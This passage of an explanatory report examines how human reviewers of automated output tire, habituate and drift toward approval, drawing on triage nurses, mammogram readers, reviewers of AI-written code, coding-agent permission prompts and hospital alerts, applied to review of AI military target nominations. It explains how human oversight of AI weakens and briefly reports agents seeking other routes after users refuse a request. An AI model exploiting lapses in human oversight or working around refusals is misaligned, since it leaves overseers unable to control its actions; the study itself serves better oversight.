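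The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maier and her co-author Julia Allan refereed the Swedish study, according to Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File*. Allan had earlier reported that nurses on a similar helpline became more cautious the longer they had worked since their last break. Yet she called the Swedish study elegantly designed, accepted that its data justified its conclusions, and agreed that the rise in urgency over the day might come from the mix of calls.

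Ratings also rose with the number of calls a nurse had taken in an afternoon or night shift. She still questioned why the mix of calls would explain this if nurses start at many different times. Andersson and colleagues replied that start times cluster in two or three blocks, so a nurse's later calls still tend to come later in the day.

Allan also pointed to decisions where time of day should matter less, such as whether staff wash their hands when they enter a ward. The researchers conceded that time of day is a worse measure in some settings than in others. Those studies remain the best reason to think the Swedish result does not hold everywhere.

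Almost no studies have measured decision fatigue directly. *Clinical decision fatigue* (2025), a review of 43 papers, lists only one that measured it in a medical setting. The others inferred it from what people decided.

For *Intensive care physicians’ experiences of decision fatigue*, Schiessl, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 doctors in Germany. The doctors said that a run of small decisions, such as whether a patient may take a sip of water, was often more exhausting than a few big ones. When tired, some preferred whichever option would lead to the fewest further decisions. They felt that fatigue affected their decisions less in emergencies and in grave cases, because they followed rehearsed routines in emergencies and made the gravest choices with colleagues, often over days.

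The doctors are reporting impressions, which may be wrong, since the Israeli parole board members had not noticed the pattern in their own rulings. If the doctors are right, serious decisions withstand fatigue better mainly because people make them with colleagues, time and rehearsal. An officer who spends 20 seconds alone on a nomination has little time and little help from colleagues.

### Too much to handle at once

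A doctor can also be overloaded at the start of a shift. In the working paper *Thinking versus Doing*, Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026) studied two years of records from the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. They used what was known about each patient on arrival to predict how much work that patient would need. They defined a doctor's *cognitive load* as the predicted work for all their other patients over the preceding 90 minutes. Patients arrived unpredictably and went to doctors nearly at random, so the researchers could compare the same doctor under high and low load, at the same time of day and point in the shift.

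Doctors under higher load thought less and tested more. When load rose by one standard deviation, they

- ordered 4 percent more diagnostic tests in their first batch of orders,
- ordered 7 percent more of the 25 most common tests and 5 percent fewer of the rarer, more targeted ones,
- spent 7 percent less time editing their notes on the patient.

Their first orders also did less to narrow down the possible diagnoses. Orders for medication, which follow more standard rules, did not change.

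Doctors were 28 percent more likely to admit a similar patient to hospital when their load was in the highest tenth than when it was in the lowest. The extra patients they admitted were healthier than those they usually admitted, which suggests that busy doctors were being cautious. The 28 percent figure is less reliable than the figures for tests, because Handel and colleagues measured load by its peak during the whole visit. Patients who need admission may stay longer, which gives the load more time to reach a high peak.

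The result fits rational inattention well, which is unsurprising because Matějka helped write the paper. It is also consistent with the Swedish study, where nurses took one call at a time and had no more to handle at once at the end of a shift than at the start. Earlier work may make thinking only slightly harder, even if having more to handle at once makes it much harder.

The shift from targeted to common tests is the most worrying part for target review. An overloaded reviewer may look busy running every standard check, such as the voice check in the Lavender testimony, but skip the unusual check that a particular file needs.

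### Decisions, hours, workload and time of day

Much of the disagreement comes from using one name for four different things.

| What the researchers measured | Example | What tends to change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions already made | Analysts' earlier forecasts that day | Hours worked, hour of day |
| Hours worked | Nurses at the end and start of a shift | Decisions already made |
| Current workload | An emergency doctor's other patients | Crowding, waiting times |
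| Hour of day | Loan approvals around midday | The kind of case, meals, sleepiness |

Even the definitions of decision fatigue conflict. Maier and colleagues define it by the accumulated burden of making effortful decisions, but *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care*, an interview study that Maier also led, defines it by how long someone has worked without a break. A guard who watches a quiet gate for six hours without a break would have decision fatigue by the second definition but hardly by the first.

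The Swedish comparison of shifts held the time of day constant, but hours worked and decisions made varied together. Ratings barely changed, so neither seems to matter much at that pace. The parole data don't cleanly separate the two either.

Software that nominates targets can multiply the decisions a person makes in an hour without lengthening the shift. The Swedish nurses near the end of their morning shift had taken about four calls an hour. If 20 people shared the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would make 25 decisions in half an hour, about as many as the nurses made all morning. Each decision would be much shorter than a call, so the total effort might be smaller. The nurses' results cannot show whether 25 quick decisions tire a person more or less than 25 long ones.

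## Do people miss more the longer they search?

Researchers can count mistakes in studies of search tasks, unlike in the Swedish study of nurses, because someone knows, or later finds out, which images contained a problem. In many such experiments, people miss more rare signals as time goes on, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. In English breast screening, where experts examined the X-rays of more than a million women, the share of cancers they caught did not measurably fall over a long session, but they became less and less willing to call women back for further tests.

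### Radar watches and the clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

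In Mackworth's *clock test*, observers spent two hours watching a hand that moved in regular steps and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. Their accuracy dropped by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the drop. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

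Hundreds of laboratory studies followed, but few researchers looked at people doing their actual jobs. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 publications on the vigilance decrement and only four earlier studies of real work:

- A British wartime report found that radar operators got worse after 30 minutes when they searched for submarines and after 45 minutes when they searched for aircraft. It gives few details of the method and does not say how many operators took part.
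- Sixteen radar operators who had simulated data mixed into live air traffic showed no decline.
- Airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour caught as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes, though detection did fall over time when the bags came quickly.
- Norwegian radiologists found slightly fewer cancers later in a batch of breast X-rays.

### Three reasons for missing a signal

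People who report fewer signals may have lost sensitivity (d′), or they may want more evidence before they report one (a higher criterion, c). In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion rose while sensitivity stayed the same, whereas Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity.

In 1979 Raja Parasuraman suggested that both explanations could be right. In the experiments he reviewed, sensitivity fell only when items came about every 2.5 seconds or faster and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In his own first experiment, correct detections and false alarms both declined under all four conditions, which points to a rising criterion. See and colleagues challenged this rule about sensitivity in 1995, when they combined 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in most of them. But people in such experiments often give very few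 false alarms, which makes d′ hard to estimate, and *The vigilance decrement* notes that researchers have recently questioned how much sensitivity really declines.

Third, people may stop looking for a while. Suppose a reviewer who reads every nomination rejects 84 percent of invalid ones and 16 percent of valid ones, so that d′ = 2 and c = 0. If this reviewer reads only every second nomination and approves the rest, the two rates halve to 42 and 8 percent, which gives d′ = 1.2 and c = 0.8. The reviewer would seem less able to recognise invalid nominations and more reluctant to reject them, when the only change was that half of all nominations went unread.

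Parasuraman's rule implies that a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each nomination works too slowly to lose sensitivity. If such a reviewer caught fewer invalid nominations as the session went on, a higher criterion or unread files would be the more likely reason. The 1995 results make this inference less certain.

### Two readers in opposite orders

In England, two experts, known as readers, independently examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. A recall corresponds to a rejection in target review, because the reader has seen a possible problem and does not let the case pass.

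Two readers examine each batch of about 35 women, usually in the same order, so if they tire, both do their worst reading on the same women. A second reader who started from the other end would be fresh for the cases the first reader examined last. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this idea in a trial with 360 readers at 46 screening centres. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. In some same-order batches both readers worked backwards, so nobody could tell a batch's group from the direction.

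| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancer found | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Recalled for tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences is distinguishable from chance. The order also made no difference for the first and last five cases in a batch, where any benefit should have been largest. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, but the 95 percent interval nearly rules that out.

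At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where the second reader could not. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so readers may have finished before a vigilance decrement could fully develop.

Individual readers did, however, recall fewer women as a batch went on. On average they recalled 6.4 percent of the women in first position and 4.6 percent of those in fortieth, while their odds of finding a cancer stayed almost the same. The extra early recalls did not produce a difference between the two groups, perhaps because readers differ in what they find suspicious. Two readers who are both more cautious at the start of a batch may still recall different women.

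### Two hundred mammograms without a break

Many readers went straight from one batch to the next, so the trial also included much longer sessions. In the 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the data on 1,069,566 of the women and counted how many cases each reader had examined since their last break of at least 20 minutes. They used only the first reader's decisions, because no one else's opinion could have influenced them. By then they also knew which women had developed symptoms of cancer within three years of screening. Screening had found 8,761 cancers. Another 2,046 were found later, and the readers had missed some of these.

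| Cases since the last break | Women recalled | Mean time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The recall rate starts lower than in the trial report partly because these are model estimates that adjust for the women's age and earlier screening, and because the researchers left out the first case of each session. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest rates would be 28,400 recalls a year.

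Over the same 200 cases, which take a typical reader about two hours, the researchers found no significant change in the share of cancers detected, but they could not rule out a modest fall. They estimate that every five further cases multiply the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998 (95 percent interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 200 cases, the central estimate is a fall of about 8 percent, and the interval runs from a fall of 21 percent to a rise of 3 percent. An 8 percent fall would mean roughly 0.6 fewer cancers found per 1,000 women, alongside 14 fewer recalls.

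The trial's design deals with the main objection to the parole data, that weaker cases may have come later. Some readers examined a batch forwards and others backwards, and both groups called back fewer women and worked faster as they went on, so differences between the women cannot explain the pattern. The decline also appeared when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length, so differences between readers who prefer long or short sessions cannot explain it either.

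Breaks partly reversed the change. When readers returned after at least eight hours away from the screen, they recalled about 5 percent of women at first and 3.5 percent after 200 cases. When the researchers also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes, the rate fell from 4.7 percent to 3.2 percent. Tired readers would be expected to recover after a break, but these readers sped up without clearly missing more cancers, so they do not seem to have been very tired.

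Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that readers' criterion rose during a session and their sensitivity did not fall. In principle, a higher criterion should lead readers to miss more cancers as well as raise fewer false alarms. How many more they miss depends on how high the criterion was at the start. English readers begin a session by recalling women whose mammograms show only faint signs, and very few of these women have cancer. When the readers then require slightly more evidence, they raise many fewer false alarms and miss hardly any more cancers.

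### Norway: fewer false alarms and slightly fewer cancers

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists. In Norway, two radiologists score every mammogram, and any score above the lowest sends the case to a joint discussion. The next table gives the researchers' estimates for three positions in a batch, with d′ and c calculated from them.

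| Position in the batch | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |

In the Norwegian data, sensitivity hardly changed while the criterion rose steadily, which supports the English explanation even though the radiologists flagged fewer cancers. They flagged 4.0 cancers per 1,000 readings at position 10 and 3.6 at position 200, a drop of 10 percent, which is close to the central English estimate of 8 percent. The two studies' results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest, and a small loss of detections over 200 cases is plausible in both countries.

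The drop in the Norwegian study also calls for caution. Radiologists sometimes read a mammogram first because a colleague had told them it looked suspicious. They correctly flagged cancer in 7.2 of every 1,000 readings in the first three positions, but in 3.8 of every 1,000 beyond position 66. Backmann and colleagues left the first three positions out of their estimates. But if the most obvious cancers had been moved to the front, those left for later may have been harder to see, and the radiologists would then have caught a smaller share even if their performance had stayed the same. The study also did not count cancers that both radiologists overlooked, so the true detection rates are lower than the table shows.

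The radiologists, like the English readers, worked faster later in a batch. Their median time per case fell from 35 seconds at position 10 to 23 seconds at position 150. The researchers estimate that this faster pace accounts for 17 percent of the effect of position on correct detections. The English readers took longer over each case, which may be one reason working faster did them less harm.

### Why people miss rare problems

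The criterion may rise because people learn how seldom they will find anything. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images that contained a target from 50 to 1 percent. The share of targets people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent. Psychologists call this increase in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

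Wolfe's explanation, the *multiple-decision model*, describes a search as a series of steps:

1. The searcher picks out something in the image that might be a target.
2. The searcher compares it with an internal standard and reports it if there is enough evidence.
3. Otherwise the searcher looks for another candidate.
4. At some point, more searching no longer seems worthwhile, and the searcher declares the image clear.

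When targets are rare, people require more evidence before they call something a target, and they stop searching sooner. So they find fewer suspicious things and report fewer of those they find. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that the same two changes happen during a long screening session, which would explain why readers sped up and recalled fewer women for further tests.

A reader whose first ten cases are clear can learn that problems are rare and that the next ten will probably be mostly clear too. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which untrained people searched images of baggage for targets. They missed more targets as the session went on when 2 percent of the bags contained one, but not when targets were common. The gambler's fallacy would predict fewer misses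 after a run of clear bags, because people would think a target was due.

People may also miss things because they have got used to pressing the same key and press it again before they have finished looking. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* names this habit as a cause in some circumstances. Giving up early may matter less when the display moves, as drone video does. The title of *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* states that conclusion for moving displays.

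Researchers have found the low-prevalence effect in students in laboratories and also, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers. Its size in a queue with 10 percent invalid nominations is less certain, because targets are usually far rarer in the real settings that worry researchers. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put prevalence well below 1 percent in cancer screening and airport checks.

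The evidence on somewhat less rare targets is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of the targets when prevalence is 10 percent or lower. But one study of chest X-rays found no effect of prevalence between 2 and 28 percent.

The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, increased detection of rare targets. These bursts also increased false alarms, as a lower criterion for reporting a target would.

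### How much evidence should a rejection require?

When invalid nominations are rare, a reviewer may be acting sensibly by requiring more evidence before rejecting a nomination. Whether this is right depends on how bad it is to reject a valid nomination or approve an invalid one.

Let P be the prevalence of invalid nominations, C(A) the cost of wrongly approving an invalid one and C(R) the cost of wrongly rejecting a valid one. The reviewer should reject a nomination when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from an invalid nomination as from a valid one, where

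β = [(1 − P) / P] · [C(R) / C(A)]

and the best criterion is c = ln β / d′. With Φ as the reverse of z, which turns a distance on the normal curve back into a proportion, the reviewer rejects a share H of the invalid nominations and a share F of the valid ones:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Suppose a reviewer with d′ = 1.5 checks 100 nominations, 10 of them invalid. With a neutral criterion (c = 0), H = Φ(0.75) = 0.77 and F = Φ(−0.75) = 0.23. The reviewer catches about 7.7 of the 10 invalid nominations and wrongly rejects about 20 of the 90 valid ones.

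If both mistakes are equally serious, β = 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the best criterion is ln 9 / 1.5 = 1.46. Then H = Φ(−0.71) = 0.24 and F = Φ(−2.21) = 0.013, so the reviewer catches about 2.4 invalid nominations and wrongly rejects about 1.2 valid ones.

If a wrong approval costs nine times as much as a wrong rejection, the two ratios cancel out. β is then 9 · 1/9 = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the neutral criterion is the best one. The total costs confirm this, with one wrong rejection as the unit:

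| Criterion | Invalid caught, of 10 | Valid rejected, of 90 | Cost if mistakes are equally bad | Cost if a wrong approval is nine times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (c = 0) | 7.7 | 20.4 | 23 | **41** |
| Fitted to prevalence (c = 1.46) | 2.4 | 1.2 | **9** | 70 |
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

A reviewer who moves from the neutral to the fitted criterion makes fewer mistakes overall, 9 instead of 23 per 100 nominations. But the approval rate rises from 72 to 96 percent, and more than three times as many invalid nominations get through. An army that scored its reviewers on the share of correct decisions would reward this change. A reviewer who is neither tired nor careless could make the same change just by learning how few nominations turn out to be invalid.

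Weighing the two kinds of mistake against each other requires a moral and legal judgement that the formula cannot provide. Someone might well consider a strike on the wrong person a hundred times as bad as a missed target. With the same d′ of 1.5, the best criterion would then be −1.6, and the reviewer would catch 9.9 of the 10 invalid nominations but also reject about 72 of the 90 valid ones. Only better information or a more careful look, which raise d′, can reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

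### How target review differs from breast screening

Breast-screening readers can look at a mammogram for as long as they need, within the limits of a heavy workload, and take a break when they want one. An officer whose superiors keep asking for more targets has less freedom to do either.

Experts have sometimes done much worse when researchers controlled their pace. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which radiologists and trainees searched 100 chest scans that scrolled past at a fixed speed. The share of abnormal scans they identified fell by 41 percentage points over the session, a far larger fall than any in the screening data. However, this was a laboratory test in which half the scans were abnormal, and the researchers had not designed it to measure changes over time.

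The kind of image may also matter. A mammogram stays on the screen, unlike a radar blip, but other medical images take more work to read. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports that, in a training study of breast MRI scans, accuracy tended to worsen when readers read more than 50 in a batch. Checking a nomination against several intelligence sources may be more like reading these scans than reading a mammogram.

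The English readers are also highly practised. Every year, each must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms and take a test. Nobody has published comparable requirements for the officers who reviewed Lavender's output.

A second reader catches some of what the first one misses. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in a series of 99,013 mammograms, the first reader's decisions led to 616 cancer diagnoses. A second reader who did not know those decisions added 82 diagnoses and recalled another 612 women. The IDF's procedure also requires more than one approval, but people who know that a colleague has already approved a nomination are not independent in the same way. If they see only approved nominations, they can correct a wrong approval but not a wrong rejection.

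Breast-screening readers also find out whether they were right. Further tests show whether a woman they recalled has cancer, and centres hold monthly reviews of cancers that appeared between screenings. A target reviewer may never learn that an approved nomination was invalid, and a wrongly rejected one may drop out of the queue. Without known outcomes, neither the reviewer nor the army can tell whether a falling rejection rate means fewer false alarms, as it mostly did in England, or more approvals of invalid nominations.

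## Do people who check machine output approve more over time?

Unlike breast-screening readers, who judge the image themselves, a target reviewer checks a conclusion that a machine has already reached. The reviewer may look less closely after a long run of good output. This decline in scrutiny with repeated exposure is called *habituation*. Programmers approve more AI-written code as they gain experience with it, but nobody has shown that they let more mistakes through. The clearest sign of declining scrutiny comes from a software company's own test, in which people caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on.

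### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

AI coding agents are programs that write software and carry out other computer tasks with little supervision. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, an agent submits its work as a *pull request*, or proposed change. A human reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just leave a comment. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Together they had written 11,429 reviews in about seven months.

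The researchers sorted the reviews by how many the same person had already done, and divided them into tenths.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The rise of 14.5 percentage points compares each person's earliest reviews with their latest. The rise between the first and second halves of each person's reviews was smaller, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Of the reviewers, 52 percent became more approving and 28 percent became less so. Even in the last tenth, most reviews ended with only a comment, not an approval.

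The median time between the submission of a pull request and its review also grew, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This interval includes the time a request spent waiting, so it does not measure how long reviewers looked at the code.

Approval rose for the agents' pull requests but fell for human-written ones, so the reviewers did not simply become more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues compared reviews of both kinds from the same code repositories, where 728 people had reviewed code from both agents and humans. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7 percent of the agents' pull requests and 37.8 percent of those from humans. By June, approval of human-written code had fallen to 29.1 percent, about 10 points below the rate for agents.

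The researchers consider three explanations:

- **Justified trust.** Reviewers learned that the agents' code was usually good and were right to approve more of it.
- **Workload.** Reviewers had a growing backlog and cleared it by approving.
- **Habituation.** Reviewers got used to the agents' code and stopped inspecting it closely.

Yu and colleagues think habituation and a growing workload together best explain the rise in approvals. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. This argument is weak because comments show how many problems a reviewer mentioned, not how closely the reviewer looked. Better code gives reviewers less to comment on and more reason to approve, which would produce the same correlation.

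The other checks don't settle the question either. The pull requests did not get shorter, but a change of the same length can be better written. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is evidence against software updates being the whole explanation. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, and half of them had done about 17 reviews or fewer, too few to separate the two effects reliably. Reviewers who also assign the agents' work may have learned which tasks suit an agent, in which case the code would improve with their experience.

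The study did not measure code quality, as the researchers acknowledge, and the main agents all received updates during 2025. To decide between the explanations, they would need to know what share of approved changes later proved faulty. That share should rise if the code stayed equally good and reviewers became careless, and stay level or fall if the code improved and reviewers noticed.

### How much should trust grow?

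Some growth in trust is reasonable, and a simple calculation shows how much. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) represents a person's trust in a robot by a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that shifts after each success or failure. Let the reviewer's starting opinion be worth *a* correct outputs and *b* wrong ones. After *s* further correct outputs and *f* wrong ones, a reviewer who weighs all of them equally should expect this share of the next outputs to be correct:

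(a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

Suppose two reviewers start out expecting 90 percent of nominations to be valid. The first is new to the software and holds this expectation loosely, as if it came from ten cases (a = 9, b = 1). The second has seen test results for 100 nominations (a = 90, b = 10). Both have a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and start with a neutral criterion, so they catch 84 percent of invalid nominations. As invalid nominations come to seem rarer, both should require more evidence before rejecting one. The table shows how large this effect should be after an unbroken run of valid nominations, if the seriousness of approving an invalid nomination relative to rejecting a valid one stays the same.

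| Valid nominations in a row | New reviewer expects valid | New reviewer catches | Reviewer with test results expects valid | Reviewer with test results catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 84% | 90% | 84% |
| 10 | 95% | 73% | 91% | 83% |
| 40 | 98% | 56% | 93% | 79% |
| 90 | 99% | 42% | 95% | 74% |

If only 90 percent of nominations were valid, 90 valid ones in a row would occur less than once in 10,000 tries, so a new reviewer who saw such a run would have good reason to think the software was more than 90 percent accurate. But a reviewer who keeps finding one invalid nomination in ten has no reason to trust the software more, however long they have worked with it.

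The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows which outputs were correct. Suppose the new reviewer's next 100 nominations include ten invalid ones. If the reviewer finds all ten, the expected share of valid nominations stays at 90 percent. If the reviewer finds only two and counts the other eight as valid, the expected share rises to 97 percent. Missed errors therefore increase the reviewer's trust, which makes later errors easier to miss.

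Three observations would suggest that a reviewer has gone beyond justified trust:

- The reviewer misses blatant errors. Someone who expects 99 percent of nominations to be valid should still reject a file whose coordinates point to the wrong building.
- The reviewer keeps approving at the same rate after learning that the software has become less accurate.
- On test cases with known answers, the share of invalid nominations caught falls further than the software's record justifies.

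Earlier studies found that a failure usually lowers trust in automation more than a success raises it, and that trust stabilizes with experience. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) builds on these findings. It uses 100 trials with an automated threat detector to estimate how much each person's trust responds to the detector's successes and to its failures, and sorts people into three types. Approval that keeps rising for months would be hard to reconcile with this work unless the software keeps improving or reviewers stop noticing its failures.

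### Permission requests from coding agents

Coding agents often ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. The user must approve or reject each request, as a reviewer does with a nomination. Nearly all of the requests are harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. The high approval rate could be appropriate, since most commands are safe.

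To find out whether people notice unsafe requests, the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. In each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command instead of the expected one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

This is much closer to a test of drift toward approval than the code-review study, because the right answer is known. It also meets the first sign of excessive trust, since 50 harmless requests are no reason to approve a command that is obviously dangerous. However, there are several reasons for caution:

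- Anthropic published the result to support a product change, in which a software check replaces most of the requests. It reports that this check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.
- Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start.
- The testers had no code of their own to lose.
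- Even early in a session they missed 83 percent of the dangerous commands, so most of the problem was there before any decline could set in.

Anthropic does not say how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the decline could reflect lower sensitivity (d′) or a higher criterion for refusing. Suppose the testers refused 3 percent of harmless commands early on, the rate at which real users refuse requests. Since they caught 17 percent of the dangerous commands, their d′ would be 0.9. If they still refused 3 percent of harmless commands later, when they caught 5 percent of the dangerous ones, d′ would have dropped to 0.2. If they refused only 0.5 percent of harmless commands by then, d′ would still be 0.9, and only the criterion would have risen.

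Over a longer period, many users stop answering approval requests altogether. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its steps, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. People who distrust the agent may also quit long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the data.

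Care in one kind of review does not seem to carry over to another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to say they often approved actions this way (70 percent) than those who had not (43 percent). These self-reports come from a single survey, so they show how common the habit is but not whether it grows over time.

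Looking more closely at a request does not help reviewers when it leaves out information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed all actions in advance, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do to the files. The soldier who clicked "accept" in Maven had a similar problem, because he had little idea why the software had flagged the target.

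Refusing can also take more effort than approving. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that when a user refuses a request, agents look for another way to finish the task. One user who had refused several requests could no longer tell whether the agent still respected the limit. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work rather than growing trust.

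### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and reminds them of overdue tests and vaccines. Doctors override between 49 and 96 percent of such alerts, and many researchers blame *alert fatigue*, in which doctors respond less to a kind of alert after seeing it repeatedly.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in New York, who had received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. Acceptance of reminders was about 30 percent lower for each additional reminder a clinician got per visit, and 10 percent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

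These comparisons are between clinicians, so they do not show whether individual clinicians change over time. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders over time and found no general decline. Only the flu vaccination reminder had an early peak followed by a drop, probably because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

Other studies did find that doctors heeded alerts less over time. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, which covers 18 months at one hospital, found that overrides increased more among doctors who received more alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that doctors at two academic medical centres overrode 83.3 percent of drug-allergy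 alerts in 2004 and 87.6 percent in 2013.

A doctor who dismisses a repeated alert may have a good reason. Clinicians in New York overrode 88 percent of repeat reminders for the same patient if they had overridden the first, compared with 52 percent if they had accepted it. The patient's situation had often not changed, so the right response was often the same. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that doctors were more likely to override each additional alert about a painkiller, and suggests that they may have known the patient already tolerated the drug.

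The code reviewers agreed with the machine more often as they repeated the task, while doctors in several of these studies overrode alerts more often. Both groups moved toward the response that takes less effort. A reviewer who approves code doesn't have to write an objection, and a doctor who dismisses an alert can continue with the prescription. But learning from experience would produce the same two trends if the agents' code was mostly good and the alerts were mostly unhelpful.

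*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied the effort needed to reject an AI's output. In it, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports, and half of them had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy hardly differed from that of the other half. A targeting system that asks for a written reason only when a reviewer rejects a nomination might have the same effect.

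### Experiments that follow people across trials

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the *habituation effect* as the difference between the outcome of a decision when the person has had the machine's advice on every decision so far and the outcome of the same decision when they get the advice for the first time. The code-review study cannot measure this effect because it did not compare experienced reviewers with newcomers on the same code. Of the 274 randomised trials of machine advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with the possibility that people change as they use the advice.

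In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for a change over time. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present, in ten training rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without it. Some participants got a recommendation, with or without further help, from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Others used a *hypothesis-driven* aid, which let them explore the evidence but recommended nothing. A control group worked alone.

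All groups were about equally accurate overall, but those who got recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. The amount of evidence needed also fell between training and testing in two of the three recommendation groups, but did not change detectably in the hypothesis-driven or control groups. People with the hypothesis-driven aid took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation.

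Benk and Miller see this as a hidden bias that recommendations create. However, it is not quite a drift toward approval, because the AI could also recommend "no", so being readier to say "yes" is not the same as agreeing with the AI more often. Participants were also very reluctant to say "yes" at first, and the recommendations moved them closer to a neutral threshold. Feedback stopped when testing began, which may have caused some of the change.

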